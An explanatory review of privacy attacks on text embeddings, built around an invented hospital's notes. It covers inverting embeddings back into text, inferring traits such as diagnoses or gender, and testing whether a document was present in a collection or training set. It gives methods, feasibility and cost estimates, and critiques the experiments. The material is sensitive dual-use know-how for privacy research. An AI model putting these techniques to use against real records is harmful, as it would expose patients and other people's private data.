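They tested 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about half the length of the beekeeper's note. The table shows the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

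| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| General instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The figures are far below 92%, even for GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92% result, which scored only 9% here on Wikipedia passages. The gap must therefore come mainly from the attack's settings and the choice of texts, and it doesn't show that encoders have become safer.

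Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and kept one candidate per round, whereas Morris and colleagues used 50 rounds and eight candidates. In the original experiment, keeping one candidate instead of eight reduced exact recovery from 92% to 41%. Elaasar and Lopes also trained their models on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested them on much shorter texts from other sources. The 92% result came from a model trained and tested on passages of the same length from the same source. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but each probably lowered Elaasar and Lopes's score.

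The health-related texts were requests that people might type to a chatbot, which Elaasar and Lopes selected with keywords such as "symptom" and "doctor". The figure for these texts therefore doesn't measure the risk to patients. Many such requests follow a common pattern, for example "What are the symptoms of...", so a language model may be able to fill in much of the wording by itself. The researchers didn't test how often the attack would guess a text correctly without its embedding.

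They also did not measure the recovery of names, numbers or other sensitive details. Exact match is a poor substitute, because a text counts as a failure even if the attack gets every name right and one small word wrong. In the clinical test, vec2text recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of extracts exactly. A reconstruction can also closely resemble the original and still name the wrong person.

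### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text needs millions of texts with their embeddings for training, and access to the encoder during the attack. Several newer attacks relax one or both requirements. Most of their results use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that the recovered and original texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Scores here range from 0 to 1.

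In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), Huang, Tsai and colleagues considered a thief who can't query the encoder but has some leaked texts paired with their embeddings. The thief uses these pairs to train a substitute that imitates the encoder, then works with the substitute. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, this attack, called TEIA, reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.22 for OpenAI embeddings on one dataset, compared with 0.14 for GEIA.

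Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of pairs much further. The attacker first trains a text generator on 150,000 public texts, using embeddings from an encoder of their own. They then embed the leaked texts with their own encoder and look for a table of numbers, W, that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's. If V holds the victim's embeddings of the leaked texts and A holds the attacker's, the best fit is

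W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

This is ordinary linear regression, and a computer can solve it in one step. The attacker multiplies each stolen embedding by W and passes the result to the generator.

With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored 0.41 against both OpenAI encoders tested. With 30 pairs it scored above 0.20. One pair gave a score of about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for random numbers in place of real embeddings, so Chen and colleagues' claim that one pair is enough for a partly successful attack is weak. Even with the attacker's own embeddings, which need no conversion, the generator scored only 0.54, so a better generator would probably improve the attack.

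*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, which learns to translate between the embeddings of two encoders without paired data. A small network for each encoder converts its embeddings into a shared form, and other networks convert the shared form back. Training aims to make an embedding return to its original value after being translated to the other encoder and back, and to give the same text the same shared form whichever encoder produced its embedding. A thief could use such a translator to turn embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a public one, then apply an inversion attack built for the public encoder. Translation errors would add to the errors of the inversion.

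A thief who can query the encoder doesn't need to train an inversion model. Raelijohn and colleagues describe ZSinvert (2025), in which a general-purpose language model writes a rough text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it. At each stage, the attack keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The same procedure works for any encoder the thief can query.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with a conversion like ALGEN's. A language model proposes possible next words. The attacker sends some of the resulting texts to the victim's encoder and uses the returned embeddings to improve a conversion between that encoder and their own. The conversion lets the attacker judge the remaining candidates without sending them. As it improves, the attack needs fewer queries for each new word. The attack made an average of 2,180 queries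 for each stolen text.

Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L score of 0.26 on web passages and 0.25 on biomedical texts when tested against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. In one example with a different encoder, it correctly recovered that a passage was about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, but added that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the industry, which the original didn't say. The attack can therefore reveal a text's subject and an unusual name, but a thief can't rely on everything in its output.

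Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text did much better than its rivals, but they limited the rivals to 1,000 pairs from general web text. Vec2text normally trains on millions, so the comparison shows which attack works best with little data, not which recovers the most text. The results also cast doubt on how useful a few leaked pairs would be. ALGEN scored 0.15 here, compared with 0.41 in Chen and colleagues' test, where the leaked texts were of the same kind as the stolen ones. Chen and colleagues report that their attack carries over to other subjects and languages, but its score seems to drop a lot in at least some cases.

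The table summarises what each attack requires.

| Attack | Must know or have access to the encoder | Queries to it | Leaked text–vector pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Raghunathan, black-box | Yes | 200,000 or more for training | None |
| GEIA | Yes | About 100,000 for training | None |
| vec2text | Yes | Millions for training, then about 3,100 per text at full strength | None |
| TEIA | No | None | About 8,000 |
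| ALGEN | No | None | 1 to 1,000 |
| vec2vec | No | None to the victim's encoder | None, but needs a set of stolen vectors |
| ZSinvert | Yes | Many per text | None |
| Zero2Text | Yes | About 2,180 per text | None |

Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes identify a system's encoder from its search results alone. Leaked pairs of text and embeddings may also be easier to get than they seem, because a customer who steals a shared index can match the text of their own documents with the stored embeddings.

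The number of queries is a modest obstacle. Zero2Text sent about 13,900 tokens to the encoder for each text. At the 2023 OpenAI price that Morris and colleagues quote, recovering all 100,000 notes in the invented hospital collection would cost about $140. It would also take 218 million queries, which an encoder's operator might notice or limit, unless the thief ran a freely available encoder on their own computer.

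### Long texts, names and numbers

An embedding has a fixed size, so a longer text usually loses more detail. In Morris and colleagues' tests on public collections, Vec2text exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, its BLEU score was only 0.15, although it still recovered about half the words. The collections also differ in subject and style, so length isn't the only cause.

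The researchers tested texts of at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Search systems often use chunks of several hundred tokens, and many encoders accept thousands. The success rate at those lengths is unknown. Recovering text from word counts also gets harder with length, but the thief already has every word and is missing only the order. With an embedding, the thief also becomes less sure of the words as the text gets longer.

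Rare words are harder to recover than common ones, but vec2text can sometimes recover words that were not in its training data. Morris and colleagues think it assembles them from familiar pieces. It might therefore recover "Ostley" correctly by joining "Ost" and "ley", or produce a similar invented name. An attacker who can query the encoder could also try a list of real village names in the recovered sentence and see which brings the sentence's embedding closest to the stolen embedding.

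Passwords are an extreme test because they have little or no meaning for an encoder to represent. Seputis and Langerak took real passwords from a 2015 leak and embedded each one separately. The model for OpenAI's encoder exactly recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as a first name followed by two digits), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The model for GTR-base recovered none.

Even the 4% is surprising for strings that can look almost random. But these passwords averaged only 3.5 to 11 tokens, and each was embedded on its own, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could recover a password from the middle of an email or a patient number from a clinical note.

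### Indexes with one vector per word

None of the experiments above measured how much text an attacker can recover from an index like ColBERT's, which keeps a separate vector for each word. Seputis and Langerak mention a classifier that other researchers built for token-level embeddings, but its purpose was to plant misleading documents in search collections.

These indexes are probably easier to invert than ordinary embeddings. A thief with the same encoder could run public text through it, collect thousands of vectors for known words, and train a classifier to predict the word for each stolen vector. The thief would have to identify one word at a time instead of reconstructing a whole passage from a single vector. A longer document would offer little extra protection, because it would only have more vectors to classify. If the index keeps the vectors in their original order, the thief would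 also recover the order of the words.

### What this means for a stolen vector store

All these experiments used embeddings that the researchers had made, usually with an encoder they knew and from texts of a length they had chosen. A thief may not know the encoder, the length of the chunks or the subject of the documents. The owner may also have added noise to the embeddings or transformed them in a way the thief doesn't know. These success rates therefore don't predict how much text a thief could recover from a particular stolen store.

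In many real thefts, the attacker would not need inversion because the system stores the readable text beside the embeddings. Inversion matters most when the two are separate, for example when a hospital keeps its notes but sends their embeddings to an outside company that runs the search. Chen and colleagues describe other ways embeddings could leak, such as through a misconfigured database or an intercepted connection between a database and an AI agent.

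Low success rates can still harm many people. A thief who exactly recovered 8% of the hospital's 100,000 notes, the rate vec2text achieved on 81-token web passages, would have 8,000 notes. Zhuang and colleagues needed about four hours on one high-end graphics processor to attack 1,000 short passages, so attacking all 100,000 notes would take one such processor about 17 days. A thief could also embed a query such as "beekeeper who takes lithium" and try to invert only the notes with the closest embeddings.

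The attacks will probably improve, so a thief who can't recover text from stolen embeddings today can try again later. The language models used in the attacks so far are small. Vec2text's networks have about 235 million parameters each. The largest model that Kim and colleagues tried in Zero2Text had 1.7 billion, and they found that larger models generally recovered more.

The evidence is strong enough to justify protecting embeddings of short texts from a public encoder as carefully as the texts themselves. Such embeddings are also hard to call anonymous under European law, since a thief could recover names from them with published code and rented computers. For long chunks embedded with a private encoder, nobody has shown either that text can be recovered at anything like the same rate or that it is safe.

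## Experiments that infer personal attributes from embeddings

An attacker who can't rebuild a text from its embedding may still be able to predict a personal attribute of its author or subject. For long chunks this may be the more practical attack, because the attacker needs only one fact, such as whether a patient has a psychiatric illness, and not the several hundred words around it.

### Training a classifier on embeddings

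Suppose a thief has the embeddings of the hospital's 100,000 notes and can use the encoder. The thief can embed other texts for which a personal trait is already known, such as published case reports about psychiatric and non-psychiatric patients, train a classifier to predict the trait from those embeddings, and apply it to each stolen embedding.

The classifier can be very simple. Logistic regression multiplies each of the embedding's 768 numbers, x₁ to x₇₆₈, by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

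probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b))

Training sets the weights and the constant. The method works if the embeddings of texts with the trait tend to lie to one side of the others, whether or not the texts mention the trait.

Some researchers use "attribute inference" for a different attack, in which a language model reads the text itself. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it that way. Results for that attack don't measure what an embedding reveals.

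### Choosing a baseline

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 notes concern patients with bipolar disorder. A classifier that flags 90% of those notes, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, classifies about 95% of all notes correctly. Always answering "no" would be correct for 99%. The classifier would still be useful to a thief, because 900 of the 5,850 notes it flags (15%) concern someone with the disorder, compared with 1% of all notes.

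The problem also arises with real data. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), Alexander, Pal and colleagues trained language models to guess applicants' gender from 8,992 letters, after replacing names and converting all gendered words to their female forms. The models reached up to 68% accuracy, but 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have done slightly better.

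Alexander and colleagues therefore put more weight on macro F1. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of each group's F1 score. A classifier that always guessed "male" would score only 0.41, because its F1 for women would be zero. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the models still did better than chance.

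A more demanding baseline is a classifier trained on word counts. If it predicts the trait as well as a classifier trained on embeddings, storing embeddings instead of words has not changed how easily the trait can be inferred. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares classifiers that use a model's internal numbers with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the raw text. The weights a classifier gives to words are also easier to inspect. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) uses them to find which terms in German résumés are most strongly associated with gender and ethnicity.

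### Guessing the author

Song and Raghunathan tested whether a sentence's embedding reveals its author. They took 250 test sentences from each of 100 to 800 authors in BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books. They gave the attacker 10 to 50 other sentences by each author. A prediction counted as correct if the right author was among the classifier's top five guesses. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors and 0.6% of the time with 800.

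Song and Raghunathan compared four kinds of embedding with a small neural network trained directly on the labelled sentences. The network did worst in every setting. Embeddings from two older encoders, Skip-thought and InferSent, did better, though their lead shrank as the number of labelled sentences grew. Embeddings from two encoders that the researchers had trained on pairs of neighbouring sentences did best, and were 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as the alternatives. Song and Raghunathan didn't test BERT on this task.

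The training method probably explains the difference. Neighbouring sentences almost always have the same author, so an encoder that learns to give them similar embeddings also learns to group sentences by author. Many search encoders are trained on questions paired with passages that answer them. The question and the passage usually have different authors, so these encoders may group text by author less strongly.

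The experiment may also overstate how well embeddings capture style. Song and Raghunathan kept the attacker's sentences separate from the test sentences, but both could come from the same novel. A classifier could then recognise a character's name or a setting instead of the author's way of writing.

A more recent test, in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), used embeddings from E5-base-v2, an encoder built for search. Researchers trained three kinds of classifier to identify which of 50 people had written a post in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. They used separate validation data to choose the best one, which had a macro F1 of 0.39. Random guessing would score about 0.02 if everyone had written equally often. The researchers didn't compare this result with one from word counts, and people who post mainly about one subject are easy to recognise by subject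 alone.

The same researchers trained a version of the encoder to produce a compressed 256-bit code. This reduced the authorship score to 0.22, but the score for predicting a news article's topic fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. Compression may therefore protect writers better than it protects the people they write about. A patient's diagnosis, for example, is usually part of a note's topic, which a search encoder has to preserve for the search to work.

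### Looking for a particular fact

If an attacker knows what kind of fact a text contains, they can train a classifier to find it from the text's embedding. Song and Raghunathan contrast their inversion attack with concurrent work by Pan and colleagues, which relies on known structures or patterns in the text. For a date of birth written as eight digits, for example, the attacker can train one classifier for each position to choose among ten digits. To look for a keyword such as "lithium", the attacker trains a yes-or-no classifier on embeddings of texts with and without the word. Both methods can recover a fact only if the text states it.

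*Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models* reports that an earlier keyword attack was highly accurate but looked for only one sensitive word at a time, worked only with English models, and required the attacker to know which model had produced the embeddings. The last requirement is now less of an obstacle, since Raelijohn and colleagues have shown that search results can reveal the model.

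The same paper describes the presence of a single sensitive word as far from a threatening privacy violation. That may be true for an anonymous sentence, but the risk is greater in a hospital. If the thief knows which embedding belongs to the beekeeper, learning that the note contains "lithium" reveals most of what the beekeeper would want to hide.

### Traits the text doesn't state

Jones and colleagues showed that ordinary words in search queries can reveal a person's age and gender. Documents contain similar clues. In the recommendation letters, "emotional" and "humanitarian" were more common in letters about women. When Alexander and colleagues removed the most telling words and retrained their models, accuracy fell by at most 5.5%, but the predictions were still better than chance.

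Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tried to predict patients' hospital-recorded race from vectors of clinical notes. The vectors came from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model rather than a search encoder, but the researchers averaged its word vectors as many search encoders do. They had already trained the model to hide race in the last token's vector, where accuracy fell to about 20%. A classifier using the averaged vectors was still right about 32% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 2,500, with five racial groups of equal size. Passing a privacy test with one vector is therefore weak evidence that other vectors from the same model are safe.

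Gender was much easier to infer. A classifier predicted it correctly from 99.7% of the averaged vectors, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues kept the recorded gender out of the model's input, but clinical notes normally call a patient "he" or "she", so the classifier may only have detected these pronouns.

Race is a better example of an unstated trait, because fewer than 1% of the summaries that the unmodified model wrote from the notes named a racial group. A classifier using the weights of single words and word pairs still predicted race correctly for 34% of the summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the clues may include other illnesses, medications and social history.

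### Word counts compared with embeddings

A neural network, a version of BERT trained on clinical text and then fine-tuned for the task, was right for 31% of the summaries, slightly less than the 34% for the classifier that used word weights. For summaries written by hospital staff, the figures were 30% and 33%. But this BERT model took the whole summary as input, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier would do with a stored embedding.

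*Blog Data Showdown* (Sinshaw, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It predicts bloggers' gender from about 3,200 posts, 52% of them by men.

| Representation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "male" | 52% |
| TF-IDF word weights | 78.0% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings | 74.8% |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 74.5% |

For each encoder, the researchers got the best result when they also gave the classifier phrases such as "my wife" and "my husband" as a separate input. Without these phrases, the Universal Sentence Encoder reached 74.4%.

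The higher accuracy with TF-IDF word weights isn't conclusive. Sinshaw and colleagues tried 28 combinations of classifier and word selection with TF-IDF, with accuracies from 59% to 78%, but reported only five set-ups with embeddings. They also used different classifiers for TF-IDF and embeddings, and neither encoder is a current search model. Results also vary greatly between collections. In an earlier study they cite, which used a much larger dataset, the best method was also based on TF-IDF but reached only 53%.

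The evidence gives no reason to assume that embeddings hide personal traits better than word counts do. Few experiments have compared the two for current search encoders or for traits of the people described in documents. A hospital could easily run this comparison by training the same classifier on word counts and on embeddings of the same notes.

### What the encoder's weights reveal

All these attacks need the embedding of a particular document. A hospital that publishes an encoder trained on its own notes creates a different risk. The encoder's weights, the numbers set during training, might retain facts about patients even if no embedding leaks.

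Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, gave invented names to the patients in notes from MIMIC-III and trained BERT on the notes. They then tried to infer which conditions each of 27,906 named patients had. In one test, they gave BERT a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ..." and measured how highly it scored each condition for the blank. In another, they trained a classifier on BERT's vector for a sentence containing a name and a condition.

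The table shows results for conditions taken from the hospital's diagnosis codes. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a condition the patient has above one the patient doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ranking conditions by how common they are | 0.926 |
| Filling in the blank | 0.614 |
| Filling in the blank, after adding the name to every sentence in training | 0.616 |
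| Classifier given the name and the condition | 0.917 |
| Classifier given only the condition | 0.932 |

The classifier scored 0.917 with the patient's name and slightly higher without it (last row), so it had mainly learned which conditions are common. When Lehman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, so that knowing which conditions are common no longer helped, the scores were mostly close to 0.5.

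A more advanced attack had unclear results. The researchers generated text with a BERT model trained on the hospital's notes and selected sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition. In 23.5% of these, the patient really had the condition, compared with 12% for a standard BERT not trained on the notes. The model may have memorised facts about patients, or it may only have learned more about which conditions are common in that hospital.

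These largely negative results apply to simple attacks on BERT. Only 0.3% of the sentences in the original notes mentioned a patient's last name, and Lehman and colleagues expected larger models to leak more. They still advised researchers to be cautious and consider releasing only models trained on notes without identifying details. The results don't show that BERT's embeddings are safe. An embedding is computed from the document itself, so it can reveal a diagnosis that the model's weights don't store.

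### When a guess about a group becomes a disclosure

Anyone who guesses that a hospital patient has a common condition will often be right, without having learned anything about that patient. A prediction discloses something about a person when that person's own record changes what the attacker has reason to believe. The size of the change depends on the classifier, while the final probability also depends on what the attacker already knew:

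odds after the flag = odds before × (share of true cases flagged / share of other cases flagged)

The hypothetical bipolar classifier flags 90% of patients who have the disorder and 5% of those who don't, so a flag multiplies the odds that a patient has it by 18. For a patient chosen at random, a flag raises the probability from 1% to 15%. A neighbour who has seen the beekeeper at a psychiatric clinic might already put the probability at 20%, and the same flag would raise it to 82%. If a thief runs the classifier on all 100,000 notes, most of the patients it flags won't have the disorder, but after a flag the neighbour could be fairly confident that the beekeeper does.

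This calculation assumes that the classifier works equally well on the person in question, but it may not, particularly if that person is unusual for their group. For example, older authors often write more formally, so a system that has learned this pattern may mistake a teenager who writes formally for an adult. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests language models on cases chosen to contradict that stereotype, and reports that they misjudge authors' ages and that their confidence is poorly calibrated.

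Sometimes the text contains no real evidence of the attribute being inferred. *DAIQ* (2025) asks language models to guess people's gender, race and social class from questions that contain no explicit demographic information, and treats any answer as a product of spurious correlations. An employer or insurer who believes such a guess can still treat the person differently, even though it reveals no fact about them. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, the possibility of inferring information about an individual is one reason to examine more closely whether data is anonymous. For a set of embeddings, that examination should include how much more accurate a classifier's guesses are than those an attacker could make without the embeddings.

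## Experiments that test whether a document was present

Learning that a document is in a collection can reveal some of what it says. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) gives the example of a medical question-answering tool for one disease. Anyone who discovers that the tool contains a particular person's clinical notes also learns that person's diagnosis. Likewise, an attacker who confirms that the beekeeper's note is in a psychiatric clinic's search index learns something private without seeing the word "lithium".

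Both examples concern collection membership. Training-set membership can matter even when no collection is left to search. For example, if a clinic trains an encoder on its notes, publishes the encoder and later deletes the notes, any remaining traces of them are in the encoder. The two kinds of membership require different attacks, and a low success rate for one does not imply a low success rate for the other.

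### Error rates and rare members

A membership attack gives each candidate document a score and flags it as a member if the score is beyond some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A looser threshold raises both. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

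As with the bipolar classifier, how often a flag is right also depends on how common the true cases are. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 documents:

| | Half are members | One in a hundred is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 10 of 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 of 5,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 9% |

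Researchers usually test their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the attacks look more effective than they would be when members are rare. For example, if someone checked all of a town's residents against a clinic's index, most of them would never have been to the clinic.

### Closeness between embeddings

Training often pulls together the embeddings of neighbouring words or sentences, so if two embeddings are unusually close, their words or sentences may have appeared together in the training data. Song and Raghunathan tested this signal on models they had trained themselves and measured success by "advantage", the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

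In one experiment, researchers trained word embeddings on half of about 150,000 Wikipedia articles and kept the other half as non-members. To test whether an article was in the training half, they took runs of five words from it and averaged the similarity between the middle word and its neighbours. The attacker's advantage was below 0.1 when the middle word was common and roughly 0.3 when it was rare. FastText leaked the least, possibly because it builds word embeddings from smaller pieces of words.

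In one experiment, sentence encoders were trained on 40 million sentences from half the books in BookCorpus. When an attacker tried to tell whether a single pair of neighbouring sentences was in the training data, the advantage stayed below 0.1 however rare the words were. Whole books were easier to detect because the attacker could average over many pairs. For books with infrequent wording, the advantage reached 0.3, but only after the attacker had learned a better measure of similarity from 10% of the training and held-out data, labelled by which set it came from.

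Song and Raghunathan summarise these results as a 30% improvement over random guessing. That figure describes the most exposed words and books, so it may not apply to clinical notes, which are closer in length to a few sentences than to a book. An attack with an advantage of 0.3 could flag 65% of members and 35% of non-members, or 31% of members and 1% of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, about 2% of the flagged candidates would be members in the first case and 24% in the second.

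Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, built a stronger attack on Word2Vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. The attacker has a person's emails and wants to know whether a company trained on them:

1. The attacker trains many small models on similar emails, adding the person's emails to half of the models. Researchers call these shadow models.
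2. In each shadow model, the attacker measures the distance between every two words that stand next to each other in the person's emails.
3. A statistical method picks up to about 50 word pairs whose distances best separate the models that had the person's emails from those that did not.
4. The attacker measures the same distances in the company's model.

The useful word pairs are those that rarely appear together elsewhere. For instance, "remote" and "work" would be closer together in a model trained on emails from late 2020 than in one trained on older emails. In the main test, the target model was trained on 10,000 Enron emails, of which one to 100 were the person's. The attack reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and was more accurate when the attacker had more of the person's emails. It still worked when the attacker trained the shadow models on a different collection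 of emails, provided there were enough of these models.

Hiding the embeddings did not stop the leak. Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked a spam filter that used the embeddings but output only "spam" or "not spam". When the filter and the embeddings were trained on different emails, the attack was 65% accurate for a target of 10 sentences and 79% accurate for a target of 1,000. When both were trained on the same emails, accuracy rose to 77% and 91%.

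They also attacked a program that predicts the next word of an email. The attack flagged 82% of the people whose emails the program had learned from, and 67% of the people it flagged were in that group. Half the people tested were in the group, so these figures imply that the attack also flagged about 40% of the others. At the same rates, if only one in a hundred people tested had been in the group, only about 2% of those flagged would have been.

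### Hidden words and clinical notes

Lehman and colleagues learned little when they probed a BERT model trained on hospital notes for the conditions of named patients. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) attacked the same group's models to determine whether a given piece of text came from the training notes.

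BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so it should predict them better in texts it has seen. Earlier attacks used this signal alone, and it is a poor one. Any medical model can fill the gap in "the patient was discharged ___", whether or not it trained on that sentence, while an odd sentence stays hard to predict even after training. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore compared the hospital model with a reference model that had learned from medical abstracts but not from the hospital's notes:

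score = E(text, hospital model) − E(text, reference model)

To calculate E, the attacker hides a random 15% of the text's tokens, adds up the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens, and averages this sum over several random selections. A low E means that the hospital model predicts the hidden tokens unusually well, which suggests that the text was in its training data.

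Comparison with a reference model raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.90 when the non-members were other notes from the same hospital. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the share of members found rose from 15.6% to 79.2%. The attack was weaker on texts of 10 to 20 tokens, where it found 68.2% of members. When the researchers pooled all of a patient's notes, it found every patient whose notes were in the training data. The attack also worked with an ordinary BERT as the reference model, giving an AUC of 0.88.

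This result contradicts the idea that BERT-style models hardly remember their training texts. However, a 10% false-positive rate is too high for an attacker to reliably pick out members from a large population. If one note in a hundred were a member, only about 7% of the flagged notes would be members.

A variant with patients' names added to the training text gave a higher AUC of 0.96, but that figure is less reliable. The non-members had no names attached, so the attack may partly have detected the names.

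Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Context Transfer*, tested a projector, a small network that converts an encoder's embeddings into input for a language model. It is part of their system for letting organisations such as hospitals exchange embeddings instead of documents. To test whether a document had helped to train the projector, they had the language model rebuild 500 training documents and 500 others from their embeddings. They used each rebuilt document's ROUGE-L overlap with the original as the membership score, assuming that the system would rebuild training documents more accurately.

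On KILT-NQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, AUC was 0.567 after the first stage of training and 0.573 after the second. On PubMedQA, a biomedical set with much longer passages, it was 0.500 and 0.512, indistinguishable from chance. Between the two stages, the share of KILT-NQ passages that an attacker could recover fell from 20.4% to 11.0%, but the membership AUC did not fall. Making text harder to recover may therefore do nothing to hide whether it was used. Because the encoder stayed fixed throughout, the experiment does not show whether anyone could identify the encoder's own training texts.

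### The choice of non-members

A membership test needs non-members for comparison, and many benchmarks for language models take them from a later date or a different source than the members. An attack can then succeed by recognising the date or source, without using the model. For example, if every member is a note from before 2024 and every non-member is from after, a mention of a newly approved drug identifies a note as a non-member. Das and colleagues found that simple classifiers that did not use the model outperformed the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks.

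In the clinical experiment, the AUC of the older attack rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when Mireshghallah and colleagues took their non-members from a different collection of medical notes, although neither the model nor the attack had changed.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed the problem by randomising. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small generative language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the order in which it was used. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from the substitutions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

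The main test used 4,832 pairs in which the model had seen the chosen document once. Training left a clear trace on average, and in 85% of pairs the chosen document had become more predictable than its partner, relative to the reference. But the trace was too small and uneven to identify single documents. Even with the ideal reference, which no real attacker would have, AUC was 0.767 and the attack found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, 79% of flagged documents are members if half the candidates are, 17% if one in twenty is, and 0.8% if one in five hundred is.

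Attackers with weaker references did worse, as the AUCs show:

| Model used for comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (best of the attacks tried) | 0.566 |
| A published earlier version of the same model | 0.603 |
| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| The ideal reference | 0.767 |

Groups of documents were far easier to detect than single documents. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. With the published earlier version, it took 87 pairs. A hospital that suspects a company of training on its notes might therefore be able to prove it, even if no single patient could.

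But the hospital would need the right notes for comparison. Inserting thousands of scientific papers also made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen, and this general improvement was larger than the effect of inserting any particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. If the comparison is bad, adding documents to the test only makes the wrong result look more certain.

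The attack also worked better on papers that the model had seen repeatedly. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 6% of papers seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to find, and the attack found 52% of StackExchange posts when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. Hospital notes can be short and formulaic, and staff may copy passages from one visit's note to the next, so the 3.8% could be too low for them.

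### From generative models to encoders

The attacks on OLMo 2 use the probability it gives each word of a text. A search encoder returns only an embedding, from which an attacker can't calculate the same scores. The figures for OLMo 2 therefore don't apply to encoders. Any membership test still needs comparable non-members, and when members are rare, false positives can outnumber true ones even if the false-positive rate is low.

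The clinical BERT results are closer, since many search encoders start out as BERT models. But a finished encoder has had further training and normally lacks the layer that predicts hidden words. Mireshghallah and colleagues didn't test how much of the leak remains after these changes. In OLMo 2, 89% of the average effect survived the further training that turns the model into a chatbot, so later training doesn't necessarily erase the evidence, but it is unknown whether the same is true of an encoder.

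Song and Raghunathan's sentence experiment is the most direct evidence because it used only embeddings, and it found little leakage for individual pairs of sentences. However, their attack lacked a reference model, which is what made the attack on clinical BERT effective. An attacker who knew which public encoder a hospital started from could check whether two neighbouring passages of a note moved closer together during the hospital's training. Neither team tried this, so the low leakage measured in 2020 is weak grounds for publishing an encoder trained on patients' notes. Training with differential privacy would put a proven limit on what such an attacker could learn.

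### Answers that depend on retrieved documents

An attacker who has stolen the index can check whether a document is in the collection without a statistical test. With the encoder and a copy of the beekeeper's note, the attacker can embed the copy and look for the same vector in the index, as long as the hospital embedded the note in one piece. Someone using the search box may be able to run a similar test if the service displays similarity scores, because an exact copy of a stored text will usually score close to 1. On a shared keyword index, the document-frequency test can reveal single words.

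A question-answering system may hide its scores and passages, but it writes its answers from the documents it retrieves. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that an attacker can exploit this even if the system never quotes a document. In the usual method, as Mu and colleagues describe it, the attacker turns the target document into a query, scores how well the response matches the document, and concludes that the document is present if the score passes a threshold.

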